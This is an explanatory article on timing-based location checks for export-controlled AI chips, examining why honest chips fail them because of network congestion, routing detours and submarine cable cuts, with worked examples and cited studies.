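# False alarms and operational failures in timing-based location checks on AI chips

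## How a timing check works and how an honest chip fails it

A timing-based location check estimates how far away an AI chip can be by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message sent over the internet. A server at a known and trusted place, called a landmark, sends the message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light in a vacuum, so a quick reply must have come from nearby.

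Interest in the method comes from export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the restrictions, has little means of following a chip once a buyer abroad has taken delivery. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives an estimate of 100,000 controlled chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range that runs from tens of thousands to a million. Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but the signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake: Brass and Aarne (2024), in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost at about $200. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and much of the later work on the subject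 builds on their proposal.)

An honest operator, meaning one who has kept the chip where the export rules permit, can still fail a timing check. A congested link, a rerouted path or a cut submarine cable can delay the reply even if the chip has not moved. If the cluster is offline or the landmark is down, no reply arrives.

This became a practical matter in 2026. On 30 November, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist GPU cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them. TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report from before the release, described location estimates based on the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee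 passed the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory for exported chips (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

### A single check from start to finish

The check begins by confirming which chip is replying, because a fast reply from another machine would not show where the chip is. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret cryptographic key into the hardware, where the owner should be unable to read it. The landmark sends a challenge, usually an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this exchange, with the landmark timing the chip's response. Converge Digest reported that, as of May 2026, Nvidia's identity check covered its Blackwell and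 Vera Rubin generations but not the older Hopper generation.

According to an unsigned follow-up to Brass and Aarne's work, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, most AI accelerators cannot run the exchange by themselves. An ordinary processor in the same machine handles the connection and relays the signed messages. An honest chip can therefore pass only if the chip, its host machine, the landmark and the network between them are all working at the same time.

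The next step is to measure the round-trip time (RTT), which is the time in milliseconds from sending a message to receiving the reply. In the unsigned document's design, the first landmark to receive a message from the chip passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range of the place where the chip is supposed to be. Each of those landmarks takes a series of measurements, typically 20, and keeps only the smallest, because most disturbances on a network only add delay. If 19 messages wait in a queue at a busy router and one does not, that one gives the best estimate of the distance. The landmark can do all the timing with its own clock, so the check need not rely on a clock in the chip.

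The landmark's clock also runs while the chip computes its answer. Signing a short message takes little time, but some proposals would require longer computations. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, worry that a well-equipped owner could extract the signing key, and propose instead to identify each chip by running a special program that reveals tiny manufacturing differences. Their test program took about 2.9 seconds per run. If the run time varied by 0.1%, the timing would shift by 2.9 ms, which corresponds to 290 km in a timing check.

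The conversion from time to distance is simple. Light covers about 200 km of fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of RTT allows at most 100 km between landmark and chip:

distance bound (km) = 100 × RTT (ms)

Brass and Aarne write the same rule using the one-way time, as 200 × T. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, write it as half the minimum RTT multiplied by two-thirds of the speed of light. They tried it on a rented Nvidia B200 chip. Their nearest measuring point recorded an RTT of 0.79 ms, which put the chip within 79 km of that point.

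The distance bound draws a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be somewhere inside it. With several landmarks it must be inside all the circles at once, so one quick reply can settle a check that slower replies to other landmarks leave open. (Some designs replace the fixed 100 km with distances calibrated on real traffic, which are tighter but can be wrong.)

The last step compares the circle with the map. If no forbidden territory lies inside, the chip passes. For a single landmark this comes down to a maximum RTT, the tolerance threshold:

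tolerance threshold (ms) = distance from landmark to nearest forbidden territory (km) / 100

An honest chip normally answers well below or only just below this figure, depending on where it is and how its traffic travels. The difference is its slack:

slack (ms) = tolerance threshold − usual minimum RTT

Slack is the extra delay a chip can have and still pass. A network fault causes a failed check only if it adds more delay than the slack.

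### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with two imaginary chips and real network measurements. In the first case, a Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in central Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and the average one-way time between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 ms. This gives a round-trip time of 9.33 ms, which places the chip within 933 km of the landmark. They conclude that the chip is very unlikely to be in China.

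The conclusion is right, but the margin is small. Brass and Aarne give no distances to China, so the distances here are straight lines calculated from map coordinates. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, which makes the threshold 13.6 ms and the slack about 4.3 ms. The eastern tip of Jilin province, where China, Russia and North Korea meet, is closer, at about 957 km from Osaka. Measured to that border, the threshold falls to 9.57 ms and the slack to about 0.2 ms. An honest chip in Tokyo would fail if its best reply came a quarter of a millisecond later than usual.

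The 933 km circle around Osaka also includes other restricted territory. Brass and Aarne count Russia among the restricted countries, and the Russian coast near Nakhodka is roughly 910 km from Osaka. North Korea begins at roughly 770 km. In a footnote, they call North Korea a theoretically possible location but say it is so poorly connected to the internet that a reply to Osaka in under 5 ms one way is extremely unlikely. That judgement is sensible, but it is an exception someone made to the rule after looking at the case, and without some such exception the Tokyo chip fails every check on a normal day.

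The slack may be larger than 0.2 ms. The 4.665 ms is an average, and a check that keeps the minimum of 20 measurements would probably find a lower figure. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 km apart, so perfectly straight fibre would give an RTT of 4 ms and a slack of about 5.6 ms against the nearest Chinese soil. The true slack is somewhere between 0.2 and 5.6 ms. Fibre is rarely straight, though, and routes often make long detours. Brass and Aarne trace a message that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart.

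The other remedy is a closer landmark. Brass and Aarne assume for their example that there is none in Tokyo. If there were one and the chip usually answered it in about 1 ms, the slack against the nearest Chinese soil, about 1,080 km from Tokyo, would rise from 0.2 ms to nearly 10 ms without moving the chip.

The chip's distance from forbidden territory limits the slack any landmark can provide. A landmark cannot be farther from the border than its distance to the chip plus the chip's own distance to the border, so the slack in milliseconds cannot exceed the chip's distance from the border in kilometres divided by 100. For a chip in Tokyo, with China as the forbidden territory, the limit is about 10.8 ms. Brass and Aarne mention Gdansk, in Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. If timing is the only evidence, a data centre there has at most about 1 ms of slack,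 whichever landmark is used.

In the second case, the Japanese company resells its chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 ms, so the RTT is 48.48 ms and the distance bound is 4,848 km. The chip fails by a wide margin, but a circle of that radius around Osaka contains all of Japan as well as Shanghai. A chip in Tokyo could produce the same RTT if its traffic took a very bad route.

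### What a slow reply can prove

Brass and Aarne write of the Shanghai chip only that "it cannot be ruled out that this chip is in China" and that further investigation is warranted. The measurement would not support the stronger claim that the chip is in China.

A short RTT is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a long RTT is only weak evidence of where the chip is, because almost anything can slow the signal down. Alpay and Alpay therefore call round-trip time "one-sided evidence." Added delay enlarges the circle of places where an honest chip could be, until the circle reaches a prohibited area.

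Alpay and Alpay tested a machine whose claimed location was Sofia, Bulgaria, and the tightest circle they obtained had a radius of 3,168 km. The measurements ruled out nine of eleven false locations but could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. Other evidence, including the network operator to which the machine's address belonged, pointed to Bulgaria. A reply can also be too slow to exclude any place at all. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so an RTT above 200 ms gives a circle that covers the whole planet. Brass and Aarne report an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

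The literature leans towards treating slow results strictly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that if measurements cannot rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume that the chip is in one. This makes sense against smugglers, because anyone can add delay on purpose and could easily exploit a rule that gave slow chips the benefit of the doubt. But it also holds operators responsible for every network fault, even though they often have no control over the route and may not know that it has changed. The paper lists the rate of false positives, and the disruption they could cause to chip users, among its open questions.

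Sources use opposite terms when an honest chip fails a check. Brass and Aarne call this a "false negative", because the test did not confirm the chip's location when it should have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and the unsigned follow-up document use "false positives" for cases where honest users come under wrongful suspicion. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who moves between the sources can easily confuse them. "Failed check" avoids the problem because it covers any check that did not confirm the permitted location, wherever the chip is.

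From some experiments with real landmarks, Brass and Aarne guess that honest chips would fail perhaps more than half the time if the check used the speed of light in a vacuum instead of in fibre. No smuggler could beat the vacuum speed, even with a radio or laser link, but using it widens the circle of possible locations. In the Tokyo example, the same 9.33 ms at 150 km per millisecond gives a bound of 1,400 km, which puts even Shanghai inside the circle. They offer the guess as a rough impression of this stricter rule, not as an error rate for the 100 km rule.

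### Silence, and when a failure becomes an alarm

A check can also fail because no reply arrives. This silent result calls for different treatment from a slow one, in which the reply arrives after the threshold, because only a slow result proves anything about the chip's location or condition. If a Tokyo chip replies to Osaka in 12 ms and the threshold for the nearest Chinese border is 9.33 ms, the chip fails the check, but its reply proves that it is within 1,200 km of Osaka, which excludes Shanghai and most of the rest of China. The reply also proves that the chip is switched on and connected, and that it still has its key.

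A chip can fail to answer a timing check for many innocent reasons, some of them part of ordinary practice. The unsigned document notes that firewalls typically block the incoming messages a check needs, so an owner has to reconfigure the network before the first check can succeed. Alpay and Alpay, who wanted their measurements to work, got timings from only 30 of 48 measuring points in one run, and their B200 machine did not respond to standard pings, so they had to time a different kind of connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method gives little visibility during shipping and warehousing, because no chip can answer until someone has installed and connected it.

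A smuggler can just as easily stop a chip from reporting by pulling out a cable. Brass and Aarne therefore list chips that do not report, or have stopped reporting, as suspicious.

Failed checks become an alarm, which goes to a person, only when somebody decides that a failure or a run of failures is worth acting on. The unsigned document proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip "only when a consistent pattern of suspicious readings emerges". Under that rule, a congested evening in Osaka produces failed checks but no alarm, whereas a rule that treats each failure as suspicious produces an alarm for every chip whose slack has run out. Avellar and Grunewald would follow anomalies with video or on-site inspections, while Brass and Aarne also consider chips that stop working when nobody can verify their location, so the choice of rule affects how much a congested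 evening disrupts the operator's work.

A false alarm is an alarm about a chip that is where the rules permit it to be. A missed diversion is the opposite error, in which somebody moves a chip to a forbidden place and no alarm follows. Greater tolerance in the rules reduces false alarms but makes missed diversions more likely. If BIS waits three days before it treats silence as an alarm, a Tokyo operator has time to repair a broken connection, but a smuggler also has time to put the chip on a plane.

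## Congestion and routing changes

When an honest chip answers late, its messages have usually either waited in a queue behind other traffic or travelled farther than normal. Queueing delay varies from one message to the next, so the verifier can correct for it by repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply. A longer route delays every message by about the same amount, so repeating the measurement does not remove the error.

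The chip in Tokyo and the landmark in Osaka illustrate both cases, with China as the only forbidden territory. The threshold is then about 9.6 ms. The chip's usual minimum RTT is between 4 and 9.3 ms. If it is 7.0 ms, the slack is 2.6 ms.

### Waiting in queues

Data crosses the internet in packets. When packets reach a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the router stores them in a queue. On a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, a queue of 25 megabytes takes 20 ms to clear, so a message that joins the back of it arrives 20 ms late. The queue may be gone a moment later, so the next message may not be delayed.

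Suppose the landmark takes 20 measurements on a busy evening and gets these RTTs in milliseconds (the numbers are made up):

7.9, 12.4, 7.1, 9.8, 15.2, 8.3, 7.0, 10.6, 7.4, 22.7, 8.8, 7.2, 11.3, 9.1, 7.0, 13.9, 8.0, 7.6, 18.5, 9.4

The 20 replies took 10.5 ms on average, which gives a distance bound of 1,050 km, so the chip fails a check that uses the average. It passes a check that uses the minimum, which is 7.0 ms, the same as on a quiet night. Eight of the replies exceeded the threshold, but one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is within range, because queues can only delay replies. For the same reason, using the minimum doesn't help a smuggled chip pass.

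The figure of 20 comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), which presents a location check for participants in blockchain networks that uses repeated packets to get past intermittent congestion. Whether 20 is enough depends on how often the queue is short. If one message in five gets through within the slack, the chance that all 20 are too slow is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. At one message in 20 the chance rises to 36%, and at one in 100 to 82%.

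This calculation assumes that each message's queueing delay is independent of the others', which is doubtful if the landmark sends the messages back to back. The 20 exchanges above would take 209 ms in total, and a burst of traffic can easily last longer. Spreading the measurements over a minute or two would take almost no extra effort and give a short burst time to clear.

Repeating the measurement makes little difference on an uncongested path. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) compared repeated pings (small test messages) between the same pairs of machines and found that, in the median case, the second-slowest ping took only 1.1% longer than the fastest. On a 7 ms path, that would be less than 0.1 ms. The median delay varied over the day by no more than 3 ms in most time zones, though it varied by 7.35 ms in Great Britain. These measurements come from PlanetLab, a research network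 with very little congestion, so delays would probably vary more in a commercial data centre. Even a daily swing of 3 ms is more than the Tokyo chip's slack, so the chip would fail the check at the busy hour every day if its minimum RTT moved with the median.

### Links that stay full every evening

The minimum only recovers the true path delay if at least one message arrives when the queue is short or empty. Some links receive more traffic than they can carry for hours at a time, typically in the evening when people are at home. During those hours the queue may shrink and grow, but it never clears, so every message has to wait.

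In the Tokyo example, suppose that the queue on such a link never falls below 6 ms between seven and eleven in the evening. The 20 measurements might range from 13.1 to 26.8 ms. The minimum of 13.1 ms gives a distance bound of 1,310 km, so the chip fails the check. Taking 200 measurements or spreading them over ten minutes would not help, because each one would still include at least 6 ms of queueing delay. Mathis (2026) warns in *Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale* that on heavily congested networks, the minimum RTT can itself include persistent queueing delay.

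Congested links are often those between networks. Adding capacity there requires two companies to agree, and neither may want to pay for it. CAIDA, an internet research centre in California, monitors these links by regularly probing the last router on the near side and the first router on the far side. Both probes share the path up to the link, so subtracting the near router's time from the far router's leaves roughly the delay of the link itself.

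Mouchet, Vaton and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Characterization and Segmentation of Internet Path Delays with Infinite HMMs*, analysed CAIDA's data for one link with periodic congestion and found three conditions. The delay's standard deviation was only 0.1 ms when the link had spare capacity, 11 ms as traffic built up, and 7 ms when the link was apparently full. The drop from 11 to 7 ms makes sense if a full queue keeps the delay near its maximum, where it can vary less. Taking the minimum of several measurements would do little to remove the delay added by such a queue.

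It is hard to tell how many links behave like this. Congestion somewhere along a path is fairly easy to detect because it increases the delay. *Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (2016) explains why identifying the congested link is much harder. Paths that cross the suspected link often share other links too, and the extra delay may occur on the return path, which can differ from the outbound one. The paper's example is a 2014 report from Measurement Lab (M-Lab), a consortium that runs public speed-test servers. The report implied that congestion occurred where networks meet, but the paths it compared could have shared links elsewhere.

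Mathis avoids part of this problem by comparing results for one internet provider's customers across several M-Lab servers in the same city. M-Lab assigns users to nearby servers without regard to speed, so each server gets a similar sample of customers. If one server gives slower results, the cause must lie on the path between the provider and that server. In São Paulo in the last week of November 2025, Telefônica customers got the same speeds from all three servers, but Claro customers did not. Claro's results for two of the servers suggested a congested link between networks. Its results for the third cut off sharply at 100 megabits per second, which suggested that something on the path limited the speed of each connection. Such a limit slows a large download but need not delay the small messages used in a location check.

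M-Lab's public charts apply the method to 50 metropolitan areas and show the worst pair of servers in each. The charts are useful for finding problems, but the worst pair is a poor guide to typical conditions, and Mathis does not estimate what share of links is congested. How much congestion a chip operator faces depends on which networks lie between the data centre and the landmark.

When a link fills every evening, the remedy is to measure at another time or from another place. At four in the morning, the queue may be empty and the measured time back to its old 7.0 ms. A second landmark also helps if its messages avoid the congested link. In practice, this means using a landmark on a different network, because one in the next building on the same network may sit behind the same queue.

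### When the route gets longer

No central authority chooses routes on the internet. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours choose which of those routes to accept. The choice usually depends first on price and contract, then on which route crosses the fewest networks. BGP does not measure distance or delay, so it can choose a route that makes a long detour through two networks over a direct route through three.

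Remote peering is a common reason for traffic to take a slower route. Many networks exchange traffic at shared sites called internet exchange points. With remote peering, a network joins an exchange in a distant city by renting a link to it. *Too Remote to Be Local* (2025) cites measurements by Mazzola and colleagues at major exchanges, where BGP often chose remote peers over local ones because the path crossed fewer networks, even though the delay was greater.

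An operator has limited influence over congestion and routing changes. *Rediscovering Recurring Routing Results* (2025), which presents Fenrir, a tool for detecting route changes, notes that operators can adjust their own settings, but the resulting routes depend on everyone's policies combined. When a contract between two companies in another country ends, a chip's path to its landmark can get longer, and the chip's owner may not hear about it.

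Now take the Tokyo chip again. Its usual minimum RTT is 7.0 ms. One afternoon a network between Tokyo and Osaka changes its routing, and the new path is 300 km longer in each direction. The message travels 600 km farther in total, and light covers 200 km of fibre in a millisecond, so:

extra delay = 600 km / 200 km per ms = 3 ms

new minimum RTT = 7.0 + 3.0 = 10.0 ms

new distance bound = 100 × 10.0 = 1,000 km

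The longer path uses up the 2.6 ms of slack, so the circle now reaches the nearest point in China, about 957 km from Osaka, and the chip fails the check. It will keep failing even when traffic is light, because the new path is longer at every hour. If the routing changes in only one direction, such as on the way back from the chip, the extra delay is 1.5 ms and the chip still passes.

Repetition generally does not help, with the small exception of repeating a measurement over different connections. Large networks often split traffic over several parallel paths and assign each connection to one of them. *Understanding Routing-Induced Censorship Changes Globally* (2024) found this inside Cogent, a large carrier, where traffic bound for Algeria took different paths depending on the sender's address and port number (a number that tells connections on one machine apart). If the paths differ in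 length, 20 measurements over one connection may all take the long one. Opening several connections with different port numbers would give the verifier a chance of measuring the short one.

### How often routes change and how much delay they add

*TRACE* (Borges, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large count of route changes. It used M-Lab's archive of traceroutes, which list the routers along a path. Of about 20 million traceroutes in the training data, 369,570 (1.85%, or roughly one in 54) were labeled as route changes. This suggests that a check at a random moment will usually find the same route as the previous check, but the figure is not a daily rate, because the time between two traceroutes on the same path varies.

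The best evidence on how long the delay stays at one level is older. Mouchet and colleagues used data from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. They included only its "anchors", which sit in data centres, universities and exchange points and so are closer to an AI chip's situation than a home connection is. For a week in May 2018, 301 anchors each pinged an anchor in Vienna three times every four minutes, and the researchers kept the lowest delay of the three. They then used a statistical model to divide each series of delays into stretches with a similar pattern.

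The delay typically stayed in one pattern for a few hours before switching to another. Over the week the model found 746 patterns, or about two and a half per path, and many paths switched back and forth between their patterns. On the path from Boston to Vienna, a fairly steady pattern lasted about ten hours on average and a more erratic one about three. If a chip's slack covers one pattern but not the other, the chip could pass the check in the morning and fail it in the afternoon even though nothing is broken.

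Of these 746 patterns, 595 always occurred with a single sequence of networks. But the delay can also change while that sequence stays the same. Between Boston and Vienna, the sequence stayed the same all week. On the return journey, one of the networks (NTT, a Japanese carrier) switched traffic between two internal paths, and the delay changed exactly when the path did. On the outward journey, the routers changed every 15 minutes, probably because the carriers were balancing load, but the researchers report no such match with the delay.

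This helps to reconcile the RIPE Atlas result with studies that describe the internet as stable. *Predicting and Tracking Internet Path Changes* (Cunha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that paths rarely change, and so proposes lightweight probing to detect the changes. The censorship study found routes that stayed the same throughout its two-week experiment, although it had deliberately picked stable ones. *RemapRoute* (Teixeira, Diot and colleagues, 2025) found that most changes affect only a few routers on a path. But even a change that small can make the path slower if one of the new routers is in another city.

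These counts don't measure how much RTT changes when a route changes, which matters more for a location check than the count. Every 100 km of detour in each direction adds 1 ms. A switch between two paths within Tokyo adds a fraction of a millisecond and is harmless. The route from Moscow to New York that Brass and Aarne traced ran through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It was 3,550 km longer than a straight line, and if the reply came back the same way, the detour added 35.5 ms.

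Sheng and colleagues measured delays between servers at known places, mostly in the United States, and found that an RTT of 30 ms could mean a distance of anything from about 400 to 1,500 km. A round trip over 400 km of straight fibre would take only 4 ms. They attributed the other 26 ms to the layout of the cables and the agreements between providers. The measurements compare different paths rather than one path over time, but they show how much delay a switch from a good path to a bad one could add. The Tokyo chip's slack of 2.6 ms is only a tenth of that 26 ms.

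### Domestic traffic that leaves the country

Some detours are permanent. If two providers in the same country have no direct connection there, traffic between them passes through a place where both have a link, possibly abroad. The unsigned IAPS outline warns that providers in regions with less developed infrastructure may send domestic traffic through points outside the country, producing misleading delays. Mathis treats such detours, which network engineers call hairpinning, as a main reason why customers of one provider can have very different minimum RTTs to servers in the same city.

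Suppose a chip and a landmark are 200 km apart in the same country. A direct path would give an RTT of 2 ms, but their providers exchange traffic only in a foreign city 800 km from both. Each message therefore travels 1,600 km one way, which gives an RTT of 16 ms and a distance bound of 1,600 km. If forbidden territory lies 1,000 km from the landmark, the chip fails the check from its first day, and waiting will not fix the problem.

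Moving a landmark closer to the chip increases the slack only if the landmark's network and the chip's network connect locally. A landmark across the street would record the same 16 ms if its messages still had to go abroad and back. The IAPS outline therefore recommends landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the chip users' providers, and advises against landmarks that rely on a private backbone, which can add delay.

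The slow path between Seoul and Shanghai in Brass and Aarne's IAPS report is far worse than any of these examples. Its average RTT was about 356 ms, compared with 349 ms from Seoul to Bratislava. Shanghai is roughly 870 km from Seoul, so a round trip through perfect, straight fibre would take 8.7 ms, and the actual average is about 41 times as long. Bratislava is about 8,200 km from Seoul, so the same calculation gives 82 ms, and the actual average is a little over four times as long.

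In the same report, the RTT between Osaka and Shanghai is about 48 ms, although Osaka is farther from Shanghai than Seoul is. The problem must therefore lie somewhere on the path between the particular networks in Seoul and Shanghai. Brass and Aarne do not identify the cause, and their figures are averages that combine delays from detours and queues. A detour alone is an implausible explanation because it would have to add almost 35,000 km in each direction, most of the way around the Earth. Congested links probably account for a good part of the delay.

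No verifier would use a landmark in Shanghai to check a chip in Seoul, but an equally slow path could also exist between two permitted places, where it would make an honest chip fail permanently.

Sheng and colleagues tested 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States, all of them at their claimed locations, which gives some idea of how often ordinary paths are too indirect. Using the fixed speed of light in fibre, they could confirm that only about two-thirds of the devices were within 1,000 km of their claimed locations, even with 450 landmarks. Using distances calibrated on real traffic raised this to about 95%. They attributed some of the remaining cases to poor connections between the device's provider and neighbouring networks. Many RIPE Atlas devices are in homes and offices, so a data centre should do better, but any scheme that uses the 100 km rule could have the same problem as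 the fixed-speed method.

### Finding the cause of a slow reply

The 20 measurements themselves contain a good clue. A verifier who keeps only the minimum throws it away. These are the made-up figures for the Tokyo chip:

| Condition | Lowest RTT (ms) | Middle RTT (ms) | Highest RTT (ms) | Distance bound (km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 700 | Pass |
| Busy evening | 7.0 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 700 | Pass |
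| Link full all evening | 13.1 | 21.5 | 26.8 | 1,310 | Fail |
| Detour of 300 km each way | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1,000 | Fail |

Queueing spreads the measurements out, while a longer route raises them all but leaves them close together. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), summarising an older study of a content delivery network, treats a large gap between the median and the minimum as a sign of queueing or of several paths. A small gap does not rule out queueing, because a queue that stays full can also give steady measurements.

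Time of day helps distinguish congestion from a route change. Congestion follows people's habits, so a delay that appears at seven every evening and disappears by midnight is very likely caused by a full link. Weekends can differ from weekdays. *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of Internet Congestion Data* (2018) shows more congestion at the weekend in New York in November 2017. A route change can happen at any hour, and it makes the delay jump between one measurement and the next.

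Moving a chip also causes a lasting change in its minimum RTT. Brass and Aarne suggest watching for such shifts as a sign of diversion, but acknowledge that changes in a data centre's connections or in the wider internet could also cause them. Frequent measurements can often distinguish a move from a network change. If a chip answers in 7.0 ms at 14:00 and in 10.0 ms at 14:04, there was not enough time to unplug it and fly it to China. If it had not responded for three days before the new figure appeared, the verifier can't rule out a move on that basis.

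A verifier can also check other machines on the same network. A route change near the data centre should delay the chip's neighbours at the same moment, whereas moving the chip would not affect their delays. Mouchet and colleagues showed that this idea works on a large scale by counting sudden changes in delay across 20,000 pairs of machines. From timing alone, they could identify a fault at AMS-IX, the Amsterdam internet exchange, that disrupted traffic for seven minutes on 13 May 2015. Counting changes across all of RIPE Atlas produced too noisy a signal, so they kept only pairs whose traffic had passed through the exchange the day before. A verifier would therefore need a record of normal routes before anything goes wrong.

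Traceroute can supply that record by sending packets with a limit on how many routers they may pass. Each router lowers the limit by one, and the router that lowers it to zero discards the packet and notifies the sender. The sender starts with a limit of one and raises it by one each time, which produces a list of routers with an RTT for each. If packets went straight from Tokyo to Osaka in last week's list and go through Sapporo in today's, the detour explains the delay.

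*The Computer System Trail* gives an example in which the first router answers in 1 ms, the second in 2 ms and the third in 100 ms. It says neighbouring routers are typically less than 40 ms apart anywhere on Earth, so it treats the jump to 100 ms as anomalous and infers that the third router's reply took a roundabout path back. That rule is too strict for a location check. Tokyo and Los Angeles are about 8,800 km apart, so a single hop across the Pacific adds at least 88 ms to the round-trip time. The verifier has to know roughly where the routers are to judge whether a jump is anomalous.

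Traceroute has other blind spots:

- It lists only the outward path. The Boston to Vienna delays changed because of the return path, which Mouchet and colleagues could see only because they had traceroutes from both ends. A verifier would need the operator's help, or a public measuring device nearby. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) notes that 810 anchors already produce such data, so a researcher can study both directions without ordering new measurements.
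- Some devices hide part of the path. Kappes, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *TTL Jumps*, found equipment in at least 47 networks that resets the packet's limit, often to a high value, so that the routers beyond it never report. At AT&T this affected more than 90% of the outgoing paths they examined that used IPv6, the newer internet addressing system.
- Where a network splits traffic over parallel paths, the traceroute may take a different path from the timed message unless both use the same port numbers.

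Software can help distinguish a routing change from a chip that has moved. Fenrir groups past routes into recurring "modes", and *Rediscovering Recurring Routing Results* reports that it can detect changes several networks away from the observer. If the Tokyo chip's delay rises to 10.0 ms and the route matches one that the verifier saw in March, when the chip was demonstrably in Tokyo, it becomes much more likely that the route changed and the chip did not move.

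TRACE is designed to recognise route changes from delays alone. Borges and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.5% and an F1 score of 0.869. (The F1 score combines the share of flagged changes that were real with the share of real changes that were flagged.) The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no change" would be right 98% of the time on their training data. Both scores are possible only if changes made up more than a third of the test cases, and changes are far rarer in real traffic. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of unchanged routes, out of 1,000 traceroutes it would flag about 49 unchanged routes and at most 18 or 19 real changes. A verifier should therefore not excuse a slow chip on the basis of such a flag alone.

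The least technical method is to ask internet providers. The IAPS outline lists this among its secondary checks, and Brass and Aarne mention providers' logs and the operators of exchange points as sources on the path a message took. A provider can often say at once that it rerouted traffic on Tuesday afternoon for maintenance or because a cable had failed. That explanation does not reduce the distance bound, though, because the chip's reply still took 10.0 ms. Only a quicker reply to some landmark can show that the chip is outside China.

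## Submarine cable cuts

A broken submarine cable can force traffic between a chip and the verifier onto a longer route, congest the remaining links, or cut off contact altogether. It can affect every data centre in a region within minutes. Many honest sites then fail the location check at once, and some will keep failing until a ship repairs the cable.

When an anchor severs a cable, the equipment at both ends loses the signal immediately. Networks that have capacity on another cable move their traffic to it, often automatically. Other networks have to send their traffic through a neighbouring network that still has a connection, however long that route is.

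Repeating the measurement does not remove the delay from the longer path. The surviving cables also carry the broken cable's traffic, so they may stay congested through the busy hours. Both effects produce slow results. A site whose providers have no other route produces silent results.

Some networks fall back on satellites, which helped keep Niger online in March 2024, according to the Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024). A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 km up, and a message and its reply make four trips between the ground and the satellite. The total distance is about 143,000 km, which takes at least 477 ms at the speed of light. Under the 100 km rule, this delay gives a distance bound of 47,700 km, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

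### How often cables fail and how long repairs take

The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the cable industry's main protection body, counts 150 to 200 faults a year. That number has stayed stable even though total cable length grew from 1 million km in 2014 to about 1.7 million km in 2025. Accidents cause 70–80% of the faults, mostly when fishing gear or anchors catch a cable. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports more than 170 repairs for 2025, or a little over three a week.

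ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026) uses ICPC data to show that the average wait before a repair rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. Across 3,053 repairs from 2007 to 2024, the median wait was 8.0 days and the mean was 22.7. Most repairs therefore began fairly soon, but a minority took months to begin and raised the mean.

The same ITU publication gives typical times for each stage of a repair:

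- Engineers take one to three days to locate the fault.
- Finding a ship, loading spare cable and getting permits takes three to five days, and sometimes much longer.
- The ship needs two to five days to reach the fault.
- The crew can recover the cable within hours in shallow water, but may need several days in deep water.
- Joining the fibres takes one to three days, and reburying the cable another one or two.
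- Final tests usually take less than a day.

Together these come to between one and three weeks if nothing goes wrong. The repair time depends heavily on where the ship is. Africa has only one permanent, dedicated repair ship, based in Cape Town, and it needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent. TeleGeography's *March 2024 West Africa Cable Faults* (2024) lists three repairs off Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2023, which took 30, 37 and 43 days.

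### The Baltic, West Africa and the Red Sea

*How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea* (Stergiopoulos, 2025) compares the delays recorded by RIPE Atlas anchors before and after each of several recent cuts. The table converts the added delay into distance at 100 km per millisecond.

| Cut | Path measured | Added RTT | Added to distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic, 17 November 2024 | Sweden–Lithuania | 10–20 ms | 1,000–2,000 km |
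| Baltic, 18 November 2024 | Germany–Finland | about 5 ms | 500 km |
| West Africa, 14 March 2024 | UK–South Africa | 20–30 ms | 2,000–3,000 km |
| Red Sea, 5 September 2025 | France–India | about 100 ms | 10,000 km |

The Baltic cuts were the least disruptive. In the first RIPE analysis, Aben found higher delays on 20–30% of the measured paths and no packet loss (messages disappearing on the way) that he could tie to the cuts. Both cables were back in service within about ten days.

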